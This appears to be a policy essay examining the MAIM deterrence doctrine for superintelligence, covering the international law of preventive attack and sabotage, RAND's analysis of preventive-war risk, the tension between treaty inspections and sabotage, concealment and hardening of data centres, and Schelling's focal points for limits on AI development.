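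Most governments and legal scholars regard preventive force as unlawful. *Preventive Attack*, an article in a Slovak law journal, distinguishes self-defence against an imminent and unavoidable threat from force against a more remote or hypothetical one. It concludes that the law still rules out the second, despite constant pressure to rethink what "imminent" means. Some of that pressure came from the United States, whose leaders promised after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to take opportunities to strike at potential adversaries, as RAND recounts in *Striking First* (2006). In 2004, a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general rejected unilateral prevention, warning that allowing one state to act this way would mean allowing all states to do so. The panel said that governments with good evidence of a distant threat should take the evidence to the Security Council.

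MAIM's defenders could draw some support from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges could not decide whether using such weapons would always be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A state whose rival was about to gain a strategic monopoly might say that its survival was at stake too. But the judges were considering which weapons a state could use in self-defence, and they did not say that it could act before there was anything to defend against. They also held that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be, which is a problem for MAIM because it works mainly by threats.

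The lower rungs of the ladder are on better legal ground, or at least less certain ground. The International Court held in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. For cyber operations, lawyers often turn to the *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of experts proposed comparing the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of a physical one. The resulting picture is roughly this:

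| Act of sabotage or spying | Likely legal position | What the target may do |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No general ban in international law, though the methods may infringe sovereignty | Protest, expel diplomats, prosecute spies |
| Covert interference that slows training but breaks nothing | Disputed: many governments see a breach of sovereignty, while Britain recognises no separate rule of that kind | Countermeasures, if the act was unlawful and the target knows who did it |
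| A cyberattack that wrecks chips or cuts off power | Probably a use of force, and an armed attack if the damage is grave enough | Countermeasures, or force if it was an armed attack |
| A missile strike on a data centre | Almost certainly an armed attack | Force in self-defence, if necessary and proportionate |

The third row is the most contentious. The *Tallinn Manual* experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was an armed attack, and the United States has long held that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence. So a Chinese cyberattack that destroyed American AI chips might give the United States a legal ground for military action. In the last row, the law clearly favours the state that MAIM is meant to restrain. If a rival fires missiles at its data centres, that state is legally the victim, even if it was building superintelligence to dominate everyone else.

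A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. AI projects do not currently break the law merely by being ambitious, so a state cannot justify sabotaging them as a countermeasure. But if two states agreed by treaty to cap AI development and one exceeded the cap, the other might lawfully disrupt the offending project without using force, unless the treaty required some other remedy. The legal case for sabotage would therefore be much stronger once a treaty existed, whereas MAIM's proponents put sabotage first and the treaty later.

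Using the threat as leverage could also weaken the resulting treaty. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. A government that accepted AI limits under threat of missile strikes could later use this rule to argue that the limits had never bound it. This may not matter much in practice, since governments have other ways to leave treaties, and pressure from espionage or minor cyber operations would probably not count as force.

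### Who is the aggressor?

Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja, who do not argue in legal terms, reply that those words describe the pursuit of total dominance. On their view, a government that threatens to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project is trying to preserve some balance of power. They think this can be a proportionate response because the rival's success might remove the nuclear deterrent that protects other countries from annihilation.

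This argument has some merit, because Webster's test makes sense if a state can wait until the last moment and still defend itself, and a strategic monopoly would mean that it could not. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought a state could act in its last window of opportunity, even if the attack was not about to begin, but only against an attacker clearly committed to an armed attack. A government committed to building superintelligence may not have decided to attack anyone.

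There is also a fairly strong case that mild sabotage is proportionate. Corrupting a training run kills nobody and may delay the developer by a few weeks, which is a small harm compared with a country losing its independence. But this comparison holds only if the project really was a bid for dominance, and under MAIM the saboteur decides whether it was.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs were autonomously engineering the next generation. They also say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and they quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage". A Chinese official could read the same remarks and conclude that an American bid for such an advantage was already under way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple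 Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the importance of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. A foreign intelligence service might see the start of a recursion in what an American manager considers automated programming. Because it would be judging a competitor, it would also have a motive to believe the worst, even if all its information was accurate.

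The argument would justify sabotage by both sides at once. Suppose the United States and China are each partway to automating AI research. Each can say that the other is bidding for dominance, so each may sabotage the other, although neither has attacked anyone. Nuclear retaliation is different, because only a state that has suffered an attack may retaliate. MAIM's own introductory essay in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, invites the United States to use the argument too, by asking how it might reasonably respond if Beijing took the lead. By 2026 at least one American analyst had answered that Washington should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, including before China developed AGI.

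The licence for preventive attack also covers attacks on the means of sabotage. In his essay for the Kreps collection, Karl Mueller notes that a state could protect its AI projects by attacking its rival's offensive capabilities before the rival used or even developed them. MAIM calls for states to expand their ability to disrupt AI projects and to let others know about it. A government that did so would give its rival a reason to attack preventively.

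Defenders of MAIM could fairly say that this symmetry helps deterrence, since a rule that restrained only one side would not last. But it is a poor answer to the charge of aggression, because an argument that both governments can use at the same moment does not identify which of them is the defender. The argument would be better if a state could claim to be defending the balance of power only after giving up the activity it sabotages in others. China could not then sabotage an American recursion while running its own. Hendrycks and Khoja do not state this condition, but they could accept it without giving up anything important, and it would supply some of the matching restraint that makes a threat easier to obey.

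### Would norms adapt?

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as officials grasp what is at stake, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think that once norms have shifted, governments will have little difficulty justifying sabotage to their own citizens and other states.

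The nuclear precedent supports MAIM less than it seems to. Governments came to accept threats of retaliation, but not attacks to stop a rival from building up its arsenal. Americans discussed such attacks early in the Cold War, and NSC-68, the 1950 paper that shaped American policy towards the Soviet Union, considered preventive war and rejected it. MAIM relies on threats of preventive attack, which the nuclear norm opposed, rather than on the threats of retaliation that it accepted.

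Their prediction also combines the norm that no state should race alone to superintelligence with the norm that any state may attack one that does. Governments could adopt the first without the second, as they did for biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Its parties may not develop biological weapons, and a party that suspects a violation may complain to the Security Council, but the convention gives it no right to bomb the laboratory. A treaty to cap AI development likewise needs only a norm against racing. The norm that permits attack is the one other governments could abuse, and a policy of announcing sabotage threats promotes it more directly than it promotes the norm against racing.

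Secret sabotage probably does less than openly threatened sabotage to legitimise preventive attack. Customary international law changes when states act in a certain way and claim the right to do so, and a government that denies having touched a data centre makes no such claim. But "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that states make their readiness to use the escalation ladder common knowledge. This would make accidental escalation less likely, but it would also turn a deniable practice into one that states publicly claim a right to.

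### What makes leaders strike first

Hendrycks and Khoja would say that any race to superintelligence creates many of these dangers, with or without MAIM. On their account, frightened governments will consider preventive attacks even if there is no doctrine, and MAIM gives them milder options to try first. Whether the doctrine makes things worse therefore depends on what drives such attacks.

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND studied this question in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive attack and applies it to AGI. RAND also published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists the four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025). The last column of the table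 below gives MAIM's own premises for comparison.

| Variable in the RAND study | Beliefs that raise the risk of attack | What MAIM's proponents argue |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage | A recursion could leave all rivals far behind |
| How effective an attack would be | Force can prevent the shift | AI projects are easy to sabotage |
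| What an attack would cost | The attacker can avoid a general war | A known escalation ladder and remote data centres would limit the danger |
| Whether conflict with the rival is inevitable | The rival will attack, or make extreme demands, once it is stronger | No state can rely on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully |

A leader who accepted everything in the last column would be close to the RAND study's worst case and would be tempted to carry out the threat. These claims would be hard to tone down, because MAIM's deterrence depends on them. The threat would not be credible if sabotage were ineffective or very dangerous to attempt, or if a rival's success were tolerable.

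They reinforce one another too, as a simplified calculation shows. (It is not taken from the study, and the numbers are invented.) Let D be the harm a state would suffer if its rival became dominant and used its power, q the chance that the rival would use it, p the chance that an attack would prevent this, and K the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile when:

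p × q × D > K

If K is 30 and p is 0.5, a leader who puts D at 100 and q at 0.2 expects an attack to avert a loss of only 10, and does not attack. Raising D to 150 increases that figure to 15, and raising q to 0.5 instead increases it to 25, both still below K. Making both changes increases it to 37.5, and the attack looks worthwhile. A doctrine that persuades leaders both that superintelligence means domination and that rivals will certainly exploit it therefore does more harm than either message would alone. Between nuclear powers, however, K may be so large that even a leader who believed both would not find an attack worthwhile.

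That fits the study's overall finding. Burdette and Demelash analysed three scenarios for preventive military action and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to attack to keep it than a state without AGI would be to attack to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. This ranking is less secure than a historical frequency because it rests on structured judgements about a technology and a crisis that nobody has yet seen, but it is plausible given their variables. A state that already has AGI knows more about what the technology can do and may have better means of attack and defence, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a strong rival on the basis of a forecast.

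If governments came to accept preventive sabotage of AI projects, the first state to reach AGI could cite that norm to justify sabotaging everyone still trying to catch up, which would help protect its monopoly. It might even do so sincerely, on the ground that a less careful developer could lose control of its AI. This is troubling for MAIM, which people usually imagine as a way for states that are behind to prevent such a monopoly.

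### The effect of believing in domination

Clark concludes from the study that the risk of conflict may depend on whether national leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that the technology will be immensely powerful. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that are behind may feel they have time to catch up, but a leader who expects AI to improve itself rapidly will not. Advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI could become may therefore not make the world safer, although Clark notes that most people would recoil from withholding this information.

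Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which may reduce the risk of preventive war but also leads states to underestimate the danger of uncontrolled AI. They give other reasons to doubt that war is likely. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity". But they think either country might accept some danger of nuclear war to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Their precedent is the danger that Washington accepted in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also warn that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan, the source of many advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

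Covert sabotage could make such a crisis harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that secret cyberattacks had already compromised it, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. States can also attack data centres physically, as Iran did in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, but the bombings make it harder to assume that no government would hit a data centre.

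MAIM itself would probably not add much to leaders' fears, because they hear the same message elsewhere. AI executives talk openly about durable leads, and Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a published doctrine adds something that slogans lack, a detailed argument that the right response to losing is to attack. James Fearon, who argues in the Kreps collection that AGI will not undo mutual nuclear vulnerability, concludes that governments have less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that another state will reach AGI first. If he is right, spreading the belief that AGI will let one state dominate creates a danger that the technology itself does not. But if AGI does threaten that vulnerability, governments may discover the danger late and with no rules in place, which is the situation MAIM is meant to avoid.

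The authors' other warning, about loss of control, seems a better starting point for a treaty. A state that fears domination wants its rival to fail but may be glad to succeed itself. If both states fear losing control of AI, each has a reason to stop its own recursion as well as the other's. In RAND's game-theoretic study of the race, the basic model ends in mutual sabotage, but conditions for cooperation can appear when the author adds cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment. Fear of losing control can also be used to justify force. *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter to defend pre-emptive action against superintelligence, though the states would first have agreed on what to forbid.

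RAND's researchers also propose protecting the AI industry against attack. According to Clark, the preventive-attack study recommends making attacks more costly by investing in data centres that are "dispersed, hardened, and redundant", so that a few vulnerable sites do not decide the outcome. Frelinger and Mueller likewise made a more resilient AI industry part of their 2026 strategy. This would lower p and raise K in the calculation above, making a preventive attack less appealing to leaders whatever they believed about superintelligence. It is also nearly the opposite of the MAIM proposal, which calls for AI projects to stay exposed.

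## Does the threat reward hiding and hardening AI projects?

Dispersed and hardened data centres, which the RAND study recommended, would make a preventive attack less tempting. But they could also make a limit on AI harder to check. Treaty inspectors need much the same information as a saboteur, who must know where a project is, what it is doing and how its operators protect it. A government that expects sabotage will want to hide this from its rival.

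In most proposals for capping AI, each government begins by declaring its AI chips and the buildings that hold them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect these declarations to bring most existing chips under control. The regime they consider sufficient would put every chip in a monitored facility, where an operator could cut the power to all of them from a single point. This would make the agreement easier to enforce, but it would also make the chips easier to sabotage. If a government still feared attack, declaring its chips and buildings would mean giving its rival a list of targets.

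### Inspection as reconnaissance

The same problem arose long before AI. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and both sides could usually gain from limits. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

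Coe and Vaynman think governments refuse because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Their formal model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches cheating in a given period. An agreement that relies on inspections has to meet two requirements:

- Transparency: τ must be high enough that cheating does not pay. Call this minimum τ_min.
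- Security: τ must be low enough that the monitoring state would still rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack or outbuild its rival. Call this maximum τ_max.

The two states can agree only if τ_min ≤ τ_max. If opening up gave the monitor no military advantage, the model would always allow a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle to arms control is therefore that the monitor cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees, rather than distrust alone.

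Negotiations between the world wars fit this account well. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in yards that spies could easily watch. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have shown how low British military stocks had fallen.

AI looks difficult on both requirements. In the model, τ_min rises when a state can arm quickly and when success would bring a large advantage. Both conditions hold for AI if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about an intelligence recursion. Military and civilian AI also look alike, so inspections must be more intrusive to reach τ_min, although τ_min itself does not change. MAIM lowers τ_max because the monitoring state has announced that it may attack and has prepared to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that saboteurs could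 target cooling, power supplies and the software that handles faulty chips. An inspector checking how a developer uses its chips would see much of this equipment.

However, a government loses little by disclosing what its rival already knows, such as the location of a data centre that is visible from orbit. The objection is therefore much stronger for activity inside data centres, and for sites the rival has not found, than for the locations of the largest data centres.

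### Would a rival know what it was looking at?

MAIM requires governments to judge one another's progress before any inspectors arrive. Arnold gives four reasons to expect mistakes.

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things for outsiders to count, but they are poor proxies for progress because a developer might advance through better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

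Progress might also come too fast for spies or inspectors to follow. A government that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough could wait for better evidence, but waiting might be disastrous. Each side knows that the other faces this choice, which gives both a reason to attack early.

AI development is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many with several sites, and more in allied countries. China can probably monitor American projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because American companies have protected their secrets poorly and an open society is easier to spy on. But Chinese companies often publish their models, which lets outsiders see some of their progress.

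Finally, espionage itself can cause escalation. A spy who learns how far a project has advanced may also learn how to copy it, so the target has no good way to tell monitoring from theft.

Arnold adds that governments would have reason to understate their progress. China might rationally spread false information to make the United States think China was further behind than it was, both to avoid sabotage and to win the race. Nuclear deterrence mostly rewards the opposite behaviour, since a nuclear power wants its rival to believe that its missiles work. Under MAIM, the leading developer is safest if it seems mediocre, and if a treaty began with declarations, they would repeat any false claims the two sides had been maintaining.

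Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems. This is a good answer to Arnold's points about proxies and speed, but it is less convincing about understatement. AI companies normally have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do, and the prospect of sabotage gives them and their governments a new reason to keep quiet.

### How many alarms would be real?

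Even quite good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it is looking for is rare. Suppose an intelligence service examines 1,000 suspected projects, of which 5% are truly near a breakthrough. It catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. (All the figures are invented.)

- Of the 50 dangerous projects, it flags 40 and misses 10.
- Of the 950 harmless projects, it flags 95.

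The share of alarms that are real is:

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

A government that sabotaged every project its spies flagged would be wrong about seven times in ten, and ten dangerous projects would continue undisturbed.

Openness could make the service's alarms much more reliable. If inspections cut the rate of false alarms from 10% to 2%, the service would flag only 19 harmless projects, and about 68% of its alarms would be real. Secrecy would make the alarms less reliable. If it lowered the catch rate to 50%, and raised the rate of false alarms to 20% because harmless projects looked suspicious too, only about 12% of alarms would be real.

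MAIM's proponents want inspections partly to prevent such mistakes. But false alarms also make an agreement harder to reach. Coe and Vaynman note that more frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that keeps its promises may still be punished as if it had broken them.

### When hiding pays

A second invented example shows what a government might consider before declaring a data centre. Suppose a declared site faces a 10% chance of attack. A hidden site faces a 30% chance if the rival discovers it, since the secrecy looks incriminating, and none otherwise. If d is the chance of discovery, hiding is safer when:

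0.30 × d < 0.10, or d < 1/3

This leaves out the cost of hiding and any benefits that a treaty gives to states that declare their sites. Changing the chances of attack changes the result considerably:

| Situation | Chance of attack on a declared site | Chance of attack on a hidden site, once discovered | Hiding is safer if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 30% | 33% |
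| The rival punishes concealment more heavily | 10% | 60% | 17% |
| An agreement protects declared sites | 2% | 30% | 7% |
| The rival attacks declared sites more readily | 20% | 30% | 67% |

The second row partly supports MAIM's defenders, because a threat aimed at concealment does discourage it. Protecting declared sites discourages concealment more in this example and requires no additional violence. The last row is the dangerous case, because a government that attacks a few known data centres to make its threats more credible also gives everyone else a reason to hide theirs.

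The best version of MAIM for a future treaty would therefore direct its threats at undeclared sites and largely spare declared ones. It could not spare them completely, because a developer might run an intelligence recursion in a declared building. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary services, which would reduce the risk to most declared sites. But a government would have to believe its rival could make this distinction correctly.

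### Could anyone hide a frontier project?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier developers need data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. If these sites are also hard to hide, they are likely to be discovered.

The 2026 evidence on size favours them. The largest operating site in November was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by the research group Epoch AI. Its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, a hundredth of that size. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

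The seabed looks like an unpromising place to hide an AI project. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a model there with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Power and cooling would be manageable, but maintenance would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians often fix network faults by hand, which they cannot do inside a sealed capsule. The construction would also be conspicuous, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites, or data centres disguised as other industrial buildings, a likelier way to evade a treaty.

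Secret sites are harder to rule out. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 130 to 150 MW, and unexplained demand of that size might show up on the electricity grid. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that some military reactors generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government might be able to power a secret site without using the grid.

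Finding a large site does not reveal what it is for, either. Epoch AI notes that one data centre can run many jobs at once and need not be devoted to training. Thermal images can show that a site is active, but not what it is used for. The satellite company SatVu released one to show that it could detect activity inside a large American data centre, which belonged to a bitcoin mining company.

Outsiders have also found only a minority of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI survey that located the data centres holding 15% of about 20.2 million frontier chips. Epoch AI could not identify the owners of hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly of millions. The survey concentrated on large sites, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Chinese sites are especially hard to find from open sources. Only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's *The Build-out*,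 a map based on Epoch AI's data, are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to help estimate that one site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of capacity. For American sites, researchers can also use permits and company announcements. The United States would probably gain more from inspections than China would, and China would risk revealing more secrets.

The argument that AI projects are too large to hide therefore holds for the largest projects of 2026 but may not last. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first, as developers learn to do dangerous work with less computing power.

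Spreading a project over many sites could bring that day closer. Ten data centres with 10,000 H100s each would together match the cluster that Teague and colleagues considered, and each would be near the limit of reliable satellite detection. There is little evidence that this works for frontier training. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the vendor Introl, describes a Chinese network that links 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Even if that figure is accurate, it may not apply to training the most advanced models. Developers also keep expanding single sites, which suggests that they still find concentration worthwhile.

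Under MAIM, governments threaten one another before any treaty takes effect, which also gives them a reason and the time to build up a secret stock of chips. Once a treaty is in force, inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a declared building, because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that inspectors would then have to search only for chips hidden before the treaty took effect. Those chips would at least lose value quickly, since a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months.

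### Is hardening too slow, or too suspicious?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a frontier data centre would be too slow and expensive, and the recent growth in data centre capacity strengthens their argument. If a government finished an underground copy of today's largest site three years from now, the largest site at that time would have about 35 times the capacity of the copy at the current pace of growth. Hendrycks and colleagues add that enlarging an underground site later would be prohibitively difficult. The pace may well slow. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028 would draw only about 2.2 times as much power as New Carlisle does now, although newer chips will do more with each megawatt.

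Other forms of protection are much cheaper than a bunker. An operator can add air defences, keep spare capacity elsewhere or improve its computer security. None of this would stop a superpower's missiles, but it could make the lower rungs of the escalation ladder less effective, and *Superintelligence Strategy* favours using those rungs.

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fortifying an AI project and refusing inspections as signs of hostile intent. This inference is plausible for a giant bunker, because few governments would accept the cost and delay without a strong reason.

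It is much less plausible for ordinary defences. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 cut off power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, but did not carry out the threat. An operator in the Gulf now has good reason to install air defences even if it has no interest in superintelligence.

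Refusing inspections can also wrongly suggest that a government is cheating. Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s, and many American officials concluded that it was hiding forbidden weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research into captured Iraqi records, argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that managed his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. A government that knows its rival is preparing sabotage would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out, even if it complied with every limit.

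Computer security creates a conflict within MAIM's strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that security at most laboratories was "remarkably lax", and they count on this to keep projects open to sabotage. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also asks developers to protect their models and research secrets from terrorists and other rogue actors. The two aims are compatible if a laboratory can keep out terrorists but stay open to a major power's intelligence service, though the range of security levels that achieves both may be narrow. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that developers could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in their own systems, until even well-resourced states had trouble getting in. A rival left with only missiles might then fire them at the wrong data centre because the developer had hidden its most advanced work.

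### Could states agree to stay visible?

Governments might see these dangers and agree to keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could keep their chips in central locations even after they no longer technically need to, leave them unfortified, and disclose how many they have and what they use them for. A state could impose part of this alone, for example by threatening to sabotage any large underground data centre during construction, but other parts would need both sides to agree.

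*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* takes the idea further and asks what a politically acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. Such an arrangement would make sabotage reliable, but each government would have to trust the other to use its access to the data centers only against a real violation. Governments that trusted each other that much might not need the threat of sabotage.

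A more promising approach is to reduce what inspectors learn. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not safely accept them on its own territory. The negotiators settled on narrower access. For one production site, American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union might still hide some violations, but they judged the monitoring good enough.

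The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would play a similar role, reporting only whether a facility complied. Coe and Vaynman say a trusted third party could help ease the trade-off they describe, but they warn that a rival might infiltrate the third party, as the CIA did in Iraq. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes less speculative tools that nuclear inspectors already use. These include cameras that show signs of tampering and checks of a building's design, which could help reveal hidden rooms full of chips.

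These tools could raise τ_max even while some threat of sabotage remained. The INF precedent is limited in an important way, though, because neither superpower had a declared policy of sabotaging the other's missile factories in peacetime, so an inspector's notes were less likely to be used to plan an attack. Politics can also change what governments will accept. In a later book, Vaynman argues that when leadership changes and social unrest make adversaries uncertain about each other, governments that had expected deception sometimes take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

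### Exposed or protected?

Several critics advise governments to do the opposite of what MAIM recommends. Mazarr wants the United States to protect its AI industry against a first strike by hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of it. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation for sabotage, harden its projects and deliberately make its progress difficult for a rival to judge. They call this risky but think it is not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination.

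The critics often recommend these measures together, as MAIM's defenders often condemn them together, but their effects on a treaty differ:

| Measure | Effect on a saboteur | Effect on checking a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fortifying a declared site | Physical attack becomes harder | Small, if inspectors can still enter |
| Better computer security | Covert interference and theft become harder | Spying becomes harder, but inspections can continue |
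| Spreading chips over many declared sites | There are more targets to hit | Inspections become more expensive, and small sites are easier to omit |
| Keeping spare computing capacity | An attack causes less delay | Inspectors must check that the spare chips stay idle |
| Building secret sites | The attacker must find them first | The declaration is false from the start |

A treaty that caps AI could tolerate the first two measures, and hardening might even help it. A government whose data centres could survive an attack would have less to fear from letting inspectors in, so in Coe and Vaynman's terms hardening would raise τ_max. MAIM's proponents cannot easily accept this solution, because their threat depends on sites being vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against a race that is both "opaque" and "heavily hardened", and the opacity is the greater danger to a treaty.

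Secret sites are the hardest to reconcile with limits, yet Mazarr wants the United States to conceal parts of its AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China followed the same advice, each government would know less about the other. Mazarr also proposes formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects, which would weaken the motive for secrecy if both sides believed them. But a government that had already hidden some of its chips would have to reveal them to make an honest declaration, and its rival would want to know what else it had left out.

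## Can limits settle anywhere if the threat has no clear threshold?

Even if both governments declared all their AI chips and let inspectors in, they would still have to agree on what nobody may do with the chips. Abecassis, like Wildeford and Delaney, doubts that AI development has an obvious place to draw a line. If there isn't one, even a rival that wanted to avoid sabotage would not know where to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable line, and that a threat can work without a precise one.

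The term "focal point" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how adversaries find limits when they cannot negotiate freely. None of these writers uses the term, but it suits their dispute because a government under threat of sabotage has to guess where its rival expects it to stop.

### Why "no gas" held

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, considers bargains in which each side would rather concede something than reach no agreement. Wherever they settle, either side might have done better by insisting on more, so neither has a logical reason to stop at any particular point. Each is guessing what the other will accept, and knows that the other is guessing too. The guessing ends when some feature of the situation makes one outcome stand out. A bargainer who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and hold firm there, but if he retreats to 49%, his opponent will expect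 him to keep going. A retreating army can make a stand at a river for the same reason. The river may not be the best position to defend, but it is a more obvious place to stop than anywhere else nearby.

Schelling concludes that tacit agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind and not merely in degree. The armies that fought in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. A rule allowing gas only for defenders, or only against soldiers, might have made sense, but any rule allowing some gas raises the questions of how much and where, whereas "no gas" is clear to everyone without discussion. In Korea, the United States used no atomic weapons, and Schelling thinks a limit on their size or targets would have been much harder to keep. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog's extracts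 from Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, includes his reason, which is that once a government has found one target that justifies a nuclear weapon, it can easily find a second that is almost as compelling.

Limits of this kind can grow stronger the longer they last. Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), describes how President Johnson spoke in 1964 of nineteen years without nuclear use, as if the record were something to protect. But a harmless exception can weaken such limits. In the 1970s, American arms controllers rejected a plan that promised clean electricity from tiny nuclear bombs detonated underground, because they wanted people to keep regarding every nuclear explosion as bad.

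Numerical limits are more promising when the parties can talk. Schelling notes that negotiators are drawn to round numbers, equal shares and precedents. The countries that paid for UNRRA, the relief agency set up during the Second World War, considered many formulas and settled on 1% of each contributor's gross national product. An AI treaty could likewise name a number and define how to measure it. But under MAIM the threats come first, and governments would convey them partly through hints and small acts of sabotage, which are poor ways to communicate a number.

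### Four tests for a limit on AI

Schelling's account suggests three tests for a limit, and AI adds a fourth.

1. It is discrete: crossing it differs in kind from staying just short of it.
2. Both sides can see it: each can tell whether the other has crossed, and knows that the other can tell too.
3. It is hard to creep past: a state cannot get what the limit is meant to deny it through a series of steps that each seem permissible.
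4. It is tied to the danger: states that respect it avoid what they fear.

The fourth test does not come from Schelling, whose focal points can be quite arbitrary. Two armies can stop at a line of latitude as readily as at a mountain range if each expects the other to stop there. But two governments could both keep to an arbitrary limit on AI and still lose control of a superintelligence.

### How gradual progress weakens a threat

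Salami slicing means taking something in steps too small to provoke a response. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis compares the problem to Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor can advance in steps, none of which clearly crosses the line. Wildeford and Delaney use the same term for gradual progress in AI.

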